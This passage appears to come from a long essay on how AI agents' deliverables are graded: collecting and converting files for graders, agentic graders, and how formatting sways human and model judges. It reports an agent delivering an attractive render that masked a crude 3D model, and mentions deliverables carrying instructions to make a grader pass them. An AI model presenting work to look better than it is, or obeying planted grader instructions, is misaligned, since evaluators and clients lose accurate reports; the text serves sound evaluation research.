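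Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with 71% in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95). The best agent now scores above 40%, so there should be many more borderline projects, and measuring agreement again would better test whether evaluators share an idea of the reasonable client.

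The standard also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator checks the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and malformed. A client who saw only the picture might well have accepted the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

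Work can satisfy a client without matching a professional's. For example, a client might happily pay for a logo that is slightly worse than the reference. METR's experience suggests that it would be useful to include some unlabelled work by a second professional and see how often it passes.

Real employers can apply a similar standard to their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the models as they would a colleague. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for employees. Judges who will use the work know what they need, but their judgements may not apply at another organisation.

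The Remote Labor Index is less informative about requests like the owner's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe its tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, and the index excludes projects that require talking to the client. An agent therefore cannot ask the client questions, as a good freelancer would when given a one-line brief.

### Scoring a question, a refusal to guess and a partial answer

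Some existing benchmarks include asking clarifying questions in the rubric, while others report how often agents ask without changing their scores. AM-Bench estimates what an answer to the agent's question would have been worth. The most informative option is to answer the question, let the agent continue, and grade its final output.

Pu and colleagues do this with a simulated user, a language model that knows the original task. It answers questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. On 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without the user and 78% with it, compared with 100% on the original tasks.

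The number of questions also matters, because each one interrupts somebody. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on those tasks when they could ask a user questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs, averaging 1.7 in those runs, while Sonnet asked in 73% and averaged 1.1. A user would probably prefer Sonnet's fewer questions, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

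Agents also ask more or fewer questions depending on what they know about the user. Sonnet asked 124 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was a busy executive, and its average share of checkpoints passed rose by 16.7 points. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the share rose by 25.6 points. An evaluator who wants to compare systems fairly should tell all of them how much the user minds being interrupted.

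For the March request, "Do you mean compared with February or with last March?" is a good question, because the answer changes the analysis and isn't in the files. "When was the grinder out of stock?" is a poor one, because the agent can look it up. If the harness cannot reply, the evaluator can record "asked" as a separate outcome and have a grader judge whether the answer would change the analysis and whether it was already in the files. Including some fully specified tasks also helps keep an agent from doing well by asking every time. If an agent asks and then carries on under a stated assumption, the grader can mark its deliverable as usual.

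An agent is right to refuse to guess when the information it needs is missing. If the shop had no stock records for March, "the data can't show the cause" might be the best answer. Here the records do show the cause, so a refusal is a failure, but a less harmful one than the confident mistake in the deck. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −w. If an agent's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)w, so it should answer only if p is greater than w / (1 + w). This threshold is 50% when w = 1 and 75% when w = 3. Many benchmarks in effect set w to 0, which makes guessing worthwhile however unsure the agent is. The evaluator should choose w based on how much a mistake would harm the user, and tell the agent the value.

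Partial answers need a score for progress as well as a verdict on acceptance. On the shortened TheAgentCompany tasks without a user, GPT-5.2 passed 66.0% of checkpoints on average but fully completed only 33.8% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Readers need both figures to see that the agent did a lot of useful work but often didn't produce a result the user could rely on. METR's maintainers also judged both acceptance and progress. They approved 68% of the human fixes but rated about 85% of all the fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

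Checkpoints should give credit for work the user could build on. The workbook does not pass, but it deserves credit for its correct breakdown, which the owner could use to find the answer. It would deserve somewhat more credit if the agent had added, "I have not worked out the cause yet", because the owner would then know what was left to do.

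## Collecting the output and showing it to the grader

Before anyone can grade a run, software has to collect the agent's output, convert it into something the grader can read and lay it out for comparison. Any of these steps can lose more of one agent's work than another's, and the resulting gap in scores can be mistaken for a difference in ability.

### What counts as submitted

The evaluator can collect the agent's final message, the files that the agent names as its deliverables, or the file-system difference, meaning everything the agent added, changed or deleted on its computer. Suppose the agents that made the March workbook and the deck both signed off with "See attached", and the deck's agent left an early draft in the folder. The grader would then receive:

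| What the software collects | Message | Workbook | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | The whole answer | "See attached" | "See attached" |
| Named files | Nothing | The workbook | The deck |
| File-system difference | Nothing | The workbook | The deck and the draft |

Collecting the message and the files together keeps the one right answer from going missing.

Some evaluators change the instructions instead. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chat products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Thinking tended to answer analytical questions with a downloadable spreadsheet or document, so the researchers told both to reply in chat, where the model graders would see the answer.

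The grader may also not see an agent's explanation of its work. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis tells agents to record any clarifying assumptions in the summary they submit with their files. But its rubric grader receives the task instructions, one rubric item and the contents of the files, and is told to use evidence from the files alone. An agent would apparently get credit for writing "I compared March with February" in one of its files but not in its summary. This is a serious problem if the evaluator accepts any reasonable reading of the request as long as the agent states it.

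Comparing the file system before and after the run shows what the agent changed even if it doesn't name the right files, and reveals damage such as a deleted customer list. But the comparison also includes abandoned drafts, so the grader may credit a correct figure that appears only in a draft, or mark the agent down because a draft contradicts the final version. It also misses anything that happened outside the file system, such as an email the agent sent. To grade that, the evaluator has to query the mail system or read the trajectory.

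Finally, some agents do the work but never hand it in. In GDPval-AA, an agent fails if it doesn't call a "finish" tool within 250 turns, even if its folder contains a complete report. By contrast, when Artificial Analysis runs the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, it grades the code as the agent left it at the time limit. Requiring the call is reasonable if users need agents that stop when the work is done, but the evaluator should report missing calls separately from bad work.

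### Unpacking, converting and cutting

If an agent puts its files in a zip archive and the collection software doesn't unpack it, the grader gets nothing, but this is easy to fix. Errors in converting files are harder to fix, because a converted file can look complete to the grader even when it has lost something important.

*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about financial spreadsheets, converts each workbook to plain text, with comma-separated values under a heading for each sheet. This is the usual practice in industry, but it drops the bold type that typically marks subtotals, the cell colours that separate one fund's section from another's and the borders that set data apart from notes. If the agent that made the March workbook had shaded the grinder's two empty weeks in red, a grader given only this text would miss the shading, though it would see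 "out of stock" typed in a cell.

Text made only from values also hides formulas. A total that an agent calculated with `=SUM(B2:B32)` looks the same as one it typed in, although only the formula will update when the owner corrects a sale. A converter that reads stored results can also show blank cells where the owner would see numbers. Common Python libraries such as openpyxl write formulas into a workbook without calculating them, so the file holds no results for them until a spreadsheet program opens and saves it. The evaluator can prevent this by recalculating every workbook before converting it.

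A file that opens in one program may not open in another. Artificial Analysis found that LibreOffice, a free office suite, could not open some Office files in GDPval's public tasks because some of their internal data was missing or malformed. It repaired the files without changing their content. Those were reference files for the agents, but an agent's own file can have the same fault, and in Harvey LAB-AA an unreadable submission scores zero. Whether that is fair depends on whether the file would open in the client's program.

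Model graders can read only a limited amount at once, so some software cuts long outputs. A fixed limit may remove most of a workbook while leaving a two-sentence message intact. Artificial Analysis shortens long tool results for the agents in its version of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, by keeping the first 20,000 characters and the last 5,000. If an evaluator cut the March workbook this way, the grader might see the first sheet and the end of the last, with no sign of what came between.

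The firm handles long documents better in GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about professional PDFs. When a model cannot accept enough images, the software combines up to four pages into one image, and if that isn't enough, it sends images of only the first pages. In that case the prompt states where the images stop, and the model still gets the full extracted text. Evaluators could show long outputs to graders in the same way.

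Removing the agents' identities can also mislead the grader. The evaluator should remove any model names from filenames, document properties and the text itself. But if the software renames `totals.xlsx` to `A2.xlsx` and leaves "see `totals.xlsx`" in the memo, the grader may conclude that the agent forgot a file. This can happen only when a deliverable has several files.

### GDPval-AA, APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB

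As of November 2026, the GDPval-AA v2.1 pipeline starts when the agent calls the finish tool with a summary and a list of files. The software unpacks zip archives and processes each file inside separately. It converts PDFs, Word documents, slides and workbooks into text and images. It then randomly labels the two submissions A and B. A judge drawn from a panel of three models receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which is better. If the task involves audio or video, the software always chooses Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, because it can process both directly.

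Giving the grader both text and images is a sensible default, since each shows some of what the other misses. Formulas can still be missing from both, because an image of a sheet normally shows only results and a text version may do the same. Sending audio and video to one judge that can process the recording itself is better than having three judges read a transcript. But those verdicts then all depend on one model's preferences, so it would help to report those tasks separately. Small errors could matter, because the top three models were within ten points of each other in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

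In APEX-Agents-AA, the grader receives the agent's final answer together with the file-system difference. The March message would therefore reach the grader unchanged, unlike in GDPval-AA. Including the answer suits the benchmark because many of its tasks don't call for a file. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of the investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents-AA call for one. The harness accepts a final answer only when the agent has completed or cancelled every item on its to-do list, so an agent could solve the task and still fail because it left an item open.

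Harvey LAB-AA uses two versions of the same document for different checks. Some of its tasks ask for redlines, which are contracts marked up with proposed edits, and agents must make these with Word's Track Changes feature. The judges who apply the rubric see the tracked changes. A separate check for hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, uses the text with every change accepted.

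Suppose an agent changes a payment term from 30 days to 45. The rubric judges are shown "30" struck out and "45" inserted, so they can credit the edit. The hallucination check is given only "45 days", which presumably keeps deleted wording from being counted against the agent. This works less well if the agent imitates a tracked change with strikethrough formatting, because the accepted text then contains both numbers. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, so the formatting alone could lead to a zero, though the agent would also have ignored an explicit instruction.

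### When model graders could not rank spreadsheets or slides

Shaik and colleagues tried to use model graders to choose good source files for their benchmark. They converted the Word documents to text and had a model compare them in pairs on five qualities, including structure, clarity of language and authenticity. They refined the criteria with three human annotators, turned the wins and losses into ratings, and kept the highest-rated documents in each field.

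The same method failed for Excel. The model's rankings differed widely between runs that took the pairs in different random orders. Shaik and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to text. A good workbook depends on how its layout, formulas, formatting and sheets work together, and little of that is visible when software writes out the cells in one long sequence. A reader of the text may see every number but miss that the assumptions are in one block and feed all the other sheets.

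With PowerPoint, extracted text captured too little of the design, so they tried images of the slides. The rankings were again unstable and shifted with incidental features such as the colour palette and the content of the pictures. In an image, the grader sees the stock photo and the sales chart together, and a general question about quality doesn't specify which of them matters. In the end, people selected the workbooks and decks by hand.

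This evidence about agents' work is suggestive but not strong, because the researchers give no figures for the instability and were ranking existing files for general quality, without a task to judge them against. "Does this deck name the right cause?" is an easier question than "Which deck is better?", and the colour palette is less likely to affect the answer. *Agents' Last Exam* uses narrow yes-or-no questions for the few outputs, such as rendered scenes, that code cannot check. The grader answers them by comparing the agent's image with a reference image, and code combines the answers into a score.

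Even if the grader is given the original file, its software may still convert the file where the evaluator can't see it. When Shaik and colleagues uploaded Word files to three chat products in April and May 2026 and asked about their contents, Claude Opus 4.7 got 91.5% of the points, GPT-5.5 Thinking 68.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3%. Claude scored 100% on comments and hyperlinks, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 6% on hyperlinks and Gemini almost nothing on comments. These scores reflect each product's file reader as well as its model. An evaluator who uses several such products to grade a marked-up contract can't assume that all the products will read the comments.

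### Graders that open files and run code

A model grader that works from a fixed rendering has no way to check what the rendering left out. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where ŷ is the verdict, x is the work under review and C is whatever else the evaluator supplied, such as a rubric. An agentic grader collects further evidence first. At each step t it takes an action aₜ, such as opening a file, and gets back an observation oₜ. It then updates what it knows:

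sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here s is the state of the grader's knowledge and u is the rule for updating it. The grader gives a verdict when it stops investigating. For the March deck, it might open the website statistics, see that visitor numbers hardly moved, and then search the stock records for a better explanation. A grader with only the slides could not check the deck's explanation.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. They took agents' work on 24 investment banking tasks from BankerToolBench, which typically call for spreadsheets, slides and reports. Two bankers used the original files to judge each of 2,464 rubric criteria. They agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

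The researchers then compared four graders. AutoRubric reads only the trajectory, not the files. Archipelago, the grader that APEX-Agents uses, reads a diff of the file system and text extracted from the changed documents. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a planned sequence of steps to find and read files. Gandalf, which the researchers built, works inside a copy of the agent's environment, where it can open the original files, run code and choose its own checks.

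The agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a grader that passed everything would be right about two-thirds of the time. To avoid rewarding that, the researchers score each grader on the failures it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that are correct, and R is the share of truly unmet criteria that the grader marks "not met". If 100 criteria are unmet and the grader marks 90 criteria "not met", 80 of them correctly, then P is 0.89, R is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84.

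Gandalf scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the best of the other graders scored 0.852 and cost five times as much. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12. The 0.012 gap with Gemini 3 Flash is too small to show that opening the files made grading more accurate, and Archipelago scored nearly as well on these tasks using extracted text. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of file access, because Gandalf received written guidance on the field's conventions and graded half a rubric in each session, whereas Archipelago and AutoRubric used a separate model call for every criterion. Grading many criteria per session probably accounts for part of the saving.

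Dücker and colleagues ran a second test on a private set of personal-productivity tasks. Gandalf led again, with 0.955 against 0.934 for the best alternative. Archipelago fell behind, while AutoRubric, which had done poorly on the banking files, came close to the top. This is probably because productivity tasks often end in a sent message or a changed calendar, which would appear in the trajectory but not in a file. If so, the best fixed view depends on where agents leave their results, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance in an open-format task.

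Tools help only if they reach the relevant evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a model grader with purpose-written checking programs on 120 runs of agents operating desktop software. The grader picks out the important steps, examines their screenshots and can ask for more. It agreed with human verdicts on 95 runs, while the programs, which read the application's actual state, agreed on 113. More screenshots would not have fixed the grader's problems, because some failed runs looked about right on screen and a screenshot of a terminal shows only the last few lines.

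A grader can also judge much of an agent's work from a careful conversion of the file. In *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the grader receives a structured version of each financial workbook and agrees with 92% of 408 expert judgements. It detected that one agent had pasted correct but fixed numbers into more than 1,000 rows where the task needed formulas. It also found a formula that summed the wrong quarters but happened to give the right value. When the researchers planted errors in good workbooks, the grader caught all five cases of values typed in place of formulas. It missed two of the four faulty colour schemes and both errors in absolute references, which use dollar signs to stop cell references from shifting when someone copies a formula.

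You et al. compared five agentic graders on three existing benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a grader can pick which of two responses people prefer, so the evidence is often already in the text and an agentic grader has less to find. For files, a reasonable compromise is to give every grader the same full rendering and let it open the originals when a criterion depends on something the rendering leaves out. If a criterion is precise enough, an ordinary program can inspect the original file instead, as in *DocOps* (2026), whose checkers matched a human auditor on 122 of 128 decisions.

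Giving a grader tools introduces new sources of error. The software described in Promptfoo's *Agent Rubric* starts the grader in an empty temporary folder by default, so the grader cannot see the work unless the evaluator changes the setting. A grader with write access could alter what it is grading, and a deliverable might contain instructions to pass it. Promptfoo recommends read-only access and instructs the grader to treat everything it reads as evidence and not as instructions.

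Graders can also run out of time. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, includes a version of Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval, and its developers sent 220 outputs to OpenAI's grader, a GPT-5 model with tools. The grader scored 219 of them and exceeded its one-hour limit on the other one. Large workbooks probably cause more timeouts than short messages, so scoring timeouts as zero would penalise some kinds of deliverable more than others.

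### Making unlike files equally visible

Every conversion loses something, and the evaluator should know what before choosing one.

| Conversion | What the grader loses |
|---|---|
| Workbook to text, values only | Formulas, charts, colours, borders, layout |
| Workbook to images | Formulas, hidden sheets, cells outside the page area |
| Slides to text | Layout, pictures, most of what a chart shows |
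| Slides to images | Speaker notes, hidden slides, animations, link addresses |
| Word document to accepted text | Deletions, which words are new, comments, styling |
| Application to screenshots | Anything off screen, and whether the program saved the change |
| Audio or video to transcript | Tone, timing, music, pictures |
| Whole run to file-system difference | The final message, sent emails, changes to online services |

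A workable checklist for a set of mixed deliverables is:

- Collect the final message and all named files from every agent, and check other systems if the task could change them. Keep drafts out, or label them.
- Unpack archives, recalculate workbooks and try a second program on any file that won't open.
- Give the grader formulas as well as values, and text as well as images. Include speaker notes, comments and hidden sheets, marked as such.
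- Choose a length limit that fits the longest deliverable. If that is impossible, say where the cut falls and let the grader ask for the rest.
- Rename files consistently, including where they mention each other.
- Record "submitted nothing", "could not open" and "grader timed out" as separate outcomes, and repair and regrade the last two where possible.
- Save exactly what the grader received, and have a person compare it with the original files for a sample of low scores.

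The evaluator can test the whole pipeline before grading any agent. They can put one fact, such as "the grinder was out of stock from 9 to 24 March", in a chat message, a cell on the fourth sheet of a spreadsheet, a chart label, a speaker note and a document inside a zip archive, then ask the grader to find the cause in each deliverable. If the grader can't find it in one of them, agents that put their answer there will lose marks.

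## How format affects human graders

Presentation may still sway a grader who sees everything an agent produced. This matters especially for human graders, because evaluators usually check model graders against human verdicts. Education researchers have studied the problem for about a century, because teachers also have to judge a piece of work's content without being distracted by how it looks.

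### The same essay in different forms

In an experiment published in 1927, James asked teachers to score four average compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor handwriting. Two months later, after the teachers had had time to forget their scores, they marked the same compositions with the good and poor handwriting swapped. The versions in good handwriting scored nine points higher.

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of 17 papers on such effects. In nearly all the experiments, graders scored versions of an essay that had the same content but differed in handwriting, errors or whether they were typed. The effect size is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

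| Change to the essay | Experiments | Effect size | An essay at the 50th percentile falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting instead of good | 9 | −0.76 | 22nd |
| More grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd |
| More spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th |

Most experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar asked graders to score content, so the two versions of an essay should have received the same mark. Teaching experience didn't seem to reduce the penalty for poor handwriting. Five handwriting experiments used practising teachers and found penalties of 0.54 to 1.30 standard deviations, while the four with trainee teachers found penalties of at most 0.70. This doesn't show that experience makes graders worse, because the practising teachers mostly marked schoolchildren's essays and the trainees mostly marked college students' essays,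 where handwriting affects marks less whoever the grader is.

A grader faced with poor handwriting may give up partway through, assign a mark after a glance, or read the whole essay and still think less of it. Giving graders more time should reduce the first two problems but may not help with the last, which psychologists call a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the judgement of another.

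Graders marked typed essays lower than handwritten ones, so ease of reading can't be the whole explanation. In one study that Graham and colleagues describe, graders said they preferred handwritten essays even though these were harder to read. They seemed to sympathise more with the writer and mentally filled in gaps, whereas they expected typed work to be fully edited. Graders of agents' work might likewise penalise a small mistake more in a slick deck than in a chat message, because the deck looks like a finished product.

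Graders in six of the seven typing experiments had been trained to use the scoring scheme, but they still marked typed essays lower. Training about the bias itself worked much better in one small experiment, where the typing penalty shrank to 0.03 standard deviations. Graders read about earlier research, practised on essays to see how presentation affected their scores, kept a mental count of errors as they read, and thought about what was influencing them before settling on a score. An earlier experiment that combined extra training with double-spaced printing reduced the penalty but did not remove it. Since the successful training included practice as well as a warning, it is unclear whether a warning alone would be enough.

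### Rewritten and reformatted AI text

Recent experiments with AI-written text have found weaker and less consistent effects. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientists' own writing with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, mostly because they were clearer and more exciting, but chose the original in a substantial share of cases. It is reasonable to prefer the clearer text, but it would be a mistake to conclude from its clarity that the science was better.

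*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to testing formatting alone. Annotators chose between two answers with the same content, one in prose and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. One annotator picked Markdown in 14 of 30 pairs, and the annotators agreed only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. This is weak evidence that people have no strong shared preference. Thirty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate preference, and an annotator who clicked at random would have produced the same results.

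*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested cues such as appeals to authority or popularity. Three computer science graduate students rated 250 pairs of answers that were identical except for an added cue. Their average ratings for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality were within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale.

The students saw both versions side by side, so they could easily notice that the text was otherwise the same. A teacher who marks only the untidy copy of an essay doesn't have that help, and neither does someone who compares a workbook with a deck on the same topic. The essay experiments are therefore probably a better guide to how graders treat deliverables in different formats, even though they are much older and concern schoolwork.

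### Votes on chatbot answers

The largest body of evidence comes from public voting sites. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) was the site's first attempt to measure how much length and formatting affect these votes. It used a style adjustment, which adds these features to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings in order to estimate and remove their effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with tone and emoji included.

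| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28, so the longer answer wins about 56% of decisive votes instead of 50%. With the same advantage in bold text, the answer with more bold wins only 50.5%.

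The formatting coefficients are small partly because the analysis also included length, and long answers tend to contain more lists and headings. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. In 2025, tone affected results about as much as formatting did. Very positive answers did slightly better and negative ones slightly worse, while the number of emoji made almost no difference.

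Even modest effects on each vote can change a ranking when many models have similar ratings. In 2024, adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *RSI Arena* applied the same method to its own votes and also found that people preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. The current version of the method runs on open-source software that Arena released as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. The coefficients don't carry over to every kind of task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in August 2025 Arena stopped using the adjustment by default for answers based on web searches, because style affected those votes differently.

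Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) found similar preferences among people who voted during their own conversations with a chatbot. Answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from 9th place to 5th when Scale AI adjusted the rankings for formatting alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, fell from 1st to 4th when the firm adjusted for length alone.

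None of these figures shows how much of the preference is bias. A maths answer that includes the working is longer, but it may win because it is also better. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised experiments would be needed to separate the effects. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies a similar adjustment to votes from a French site, warns against reading an adjusted rating as "pure skill". Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, but this correlation may not be causal either. The firm suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may instead have given better answers in ways that the analysis did not measure.

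### Experts grading files in GDPval

GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to review a task's deliverables for the first time, much longer than people take to vote on chatbot answers, but presentation still mattered a good deal to them.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it did particularly well on document formatting and slide layout, which fits its lead on every type of deliverable except plain text. GPT-5 ranked lower even though it stood out for accuracy, which included following instructions carefully and calculating correctly.

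The experts' reasons for their choices fit this pattern. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human deliverable most often because they hadn't followed instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had formatting errors that Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious.

Prompting GPT-5 to check every page as an image before submitting raised the share of agents that inspected their work visually from 15% to 97%, eliminated the black squares, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64%.

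This prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and complete, so the 5-point rise in win rate that came with it can't be attributed to format alone. But nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors, and fixing them all might have produced a larger gain.

It is also unclear how much of the experts' preference was bias. A client would send back slides with text running off the page, so the experts were right to count that against GPT-5. But an ugly deck may have made them doubt correct figures too, and their written reasons can't show how often this happened, because people don't always know what swayed them. The analysis gave each explanation only one label, so a deliverable that lost for both its layout and its reasoning would be counted under only one of them. A better test would be to fix the layout of GPT-5's files without changing the content, then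 give the original and fixed versions to different experts.

A second group of experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's deliverables that had lost to the human's. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings and preferred it to the human's in 23%. In the remaining half or so, they found it usable but weaker. Format could plausibly have decided many of these closer comparisons, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't break down the severity ratings by cause.

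Graders may also have recognised the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a high opinion of one company's products could have favoured its work without meaning to. Hiding these signs would have meant editing the deliverables, whose tone and layout the experts were also grading.

The models also had different tools. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own interface so it could use a new file-creation feature, while OpenAI's models had web search and a code interpreter. Claude's lead on files may therefore reflect Anthropic's product as well as its model. The models all date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of what experts reward than of which company's models now make the best slides.

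### Do experts miss errors in polished work?

Polish is probably a worse guide to the quality of AI work than of human work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a well-presented paper used to suggest its author had spent time on it, but AI can produce clean figures and fluent prose for a hasty study with thin results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers are especially likely to miss the errors that remain in AI-generated research, partly because training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to people. It adds that reviewers may have to check a lot of this work quickly. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how often experts are fooled.

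There is some evidence that people forgive errors in well-presented text. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes on answers based on web searches, found that users favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Citations look like evidence, and few voters will open every link to check.

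Experts can also catch errors in fluent text when finding them is their job. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), expert reviewers of AI-drafted documents about drug studies found an effect wrongly described as depending on dose, a mix-up between onset times of 7 and 11 hours, and missing control-group results. Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index rejected most of the GPT-5.5 projects that an automated judge had passed. But neither result shows how many errors the experts missed, because nobody had planted a known number of errors.

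Most of these studies also vary graders' expertise and time together. Anyone can vote on Arena after a glance, whereas GDPval's graders were specialists who had an hour or two. Education alone doesn't seem to remove the preference for length and formatting, since 89% of Scale AI's users had at least some college education. Teachers also marked untidy essays down despite their professional experience.

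My best reading of the evidence would be that expertise helps mainly when graders have the time and the source files to use it.

A retail analyst who reads the March deck for two minutes will probably notice that its explanation sounds sensible. With an hour and the website statistics, the same analyst should find that visitor numbers hardly moved. More time won't remove every effect of presentation, because the analyst may still prefer the better-looking of two correct reports. To measure the effects of polish, expertise and time separately, an evaluator could plant the same errors in plain and polished versions of a deliverable, then give them to novices and experts with either five minutes or an hour.

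### When preferring good presentation is a mistake

Whether a preference is a mistake depends on what the requester needs. If the kitchen shop's owner wants slides for a meeting with investors, legible charts and a consistent layout are part of the job. A deck that names the grinder but has text running off the page is then worse than a tidy one with the same content, and a grader should mark it down. If the owner only wants to know what to reorder, the overflowing text matters much less.

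Useful layout, such as a chart that shows the grinder's two empty weeks, deserves credit even if nobody requested it. Extra length also deserves credit if it adds evidence the owner can use, but not if it makes the answer harder to find. When two deliverables are equally sound, graders can reasonably choose the one that is more pleasant to read.

Graders make a mistake when they let presentation change their view of facts it has no bearing on. The March deck is no more likely to be right about website visitors because it has twelve slides, and the workbook's totals are still correct even though its columns are too narrow. When the request is to find the cause, a grader should not score the deck above the message for being more polished.

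Sloppy formatting is a harder case because it can be a sign that an agent didn't check its work. A grader who sees black squares in a report has reason to check the numbers more closely, but if the numbers are right, the grader should deduct marks only for the squares. The grader should also check the tidy report just as closely. Otherwise, the grader will find more errors in the untidy report simply by looking harder, and will mistake that for a difference in accuracy.

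Whether a human verdict is good evidence therefore depends on its purpose. A vote decided by nice formatting is still useful to a company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will enjoy using. But it may mislead the company about which model can find the cause of a fall in sales, especially if the voter never opened the sales records.

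## How format affects model graders

A model grader can read a forty-page report in seconds, without fatigue. But it may favor long, tidy answers, as people do in public votes, because developers train language models partly on human preferences.

### Why format might sway a model

Format most obviously comes to affect model graders through training. Developers often adjust a model's behaviour using a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. If people tended to choose answers with more headings, the reward model learns to score headings highly, whether or not they helped. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that heavier formatting predicted judges' choices 61.2% of the time, greater verbosity 58.7% and greater depth 64.7%, where chance would give 50%. Deep answers also tend to be long and structured, so these figures can't show which attribute the judges were responding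 to.

A grader can also treat length as a sign of effort. Longer answers often do cover more, but a grader that can't distinguish useful paragraphs from filler may give credit for both. Citations may sway a grader as they sway voters, and precise figures may too.

A grader may also favour text that resembles its own. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores that six models gave their own answers with the scores that other models gave the same answers. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 on average, while the others gave it 6.58. Claude 3.5 gave itself 7.04, while the others gave it 6.55. For three models the two scores differed by less than 2%, and ChatGPT gave itself a lower score than the others did. These raw averages are weak evidence of self-preference, since a model that scores every model generously would show the same gap.

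These cues probably matter more when the grader can't check the substance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge shown only the output was barely better than chance at finding errors, with balanced accuracy of 0.565. Giving it the source material raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points.

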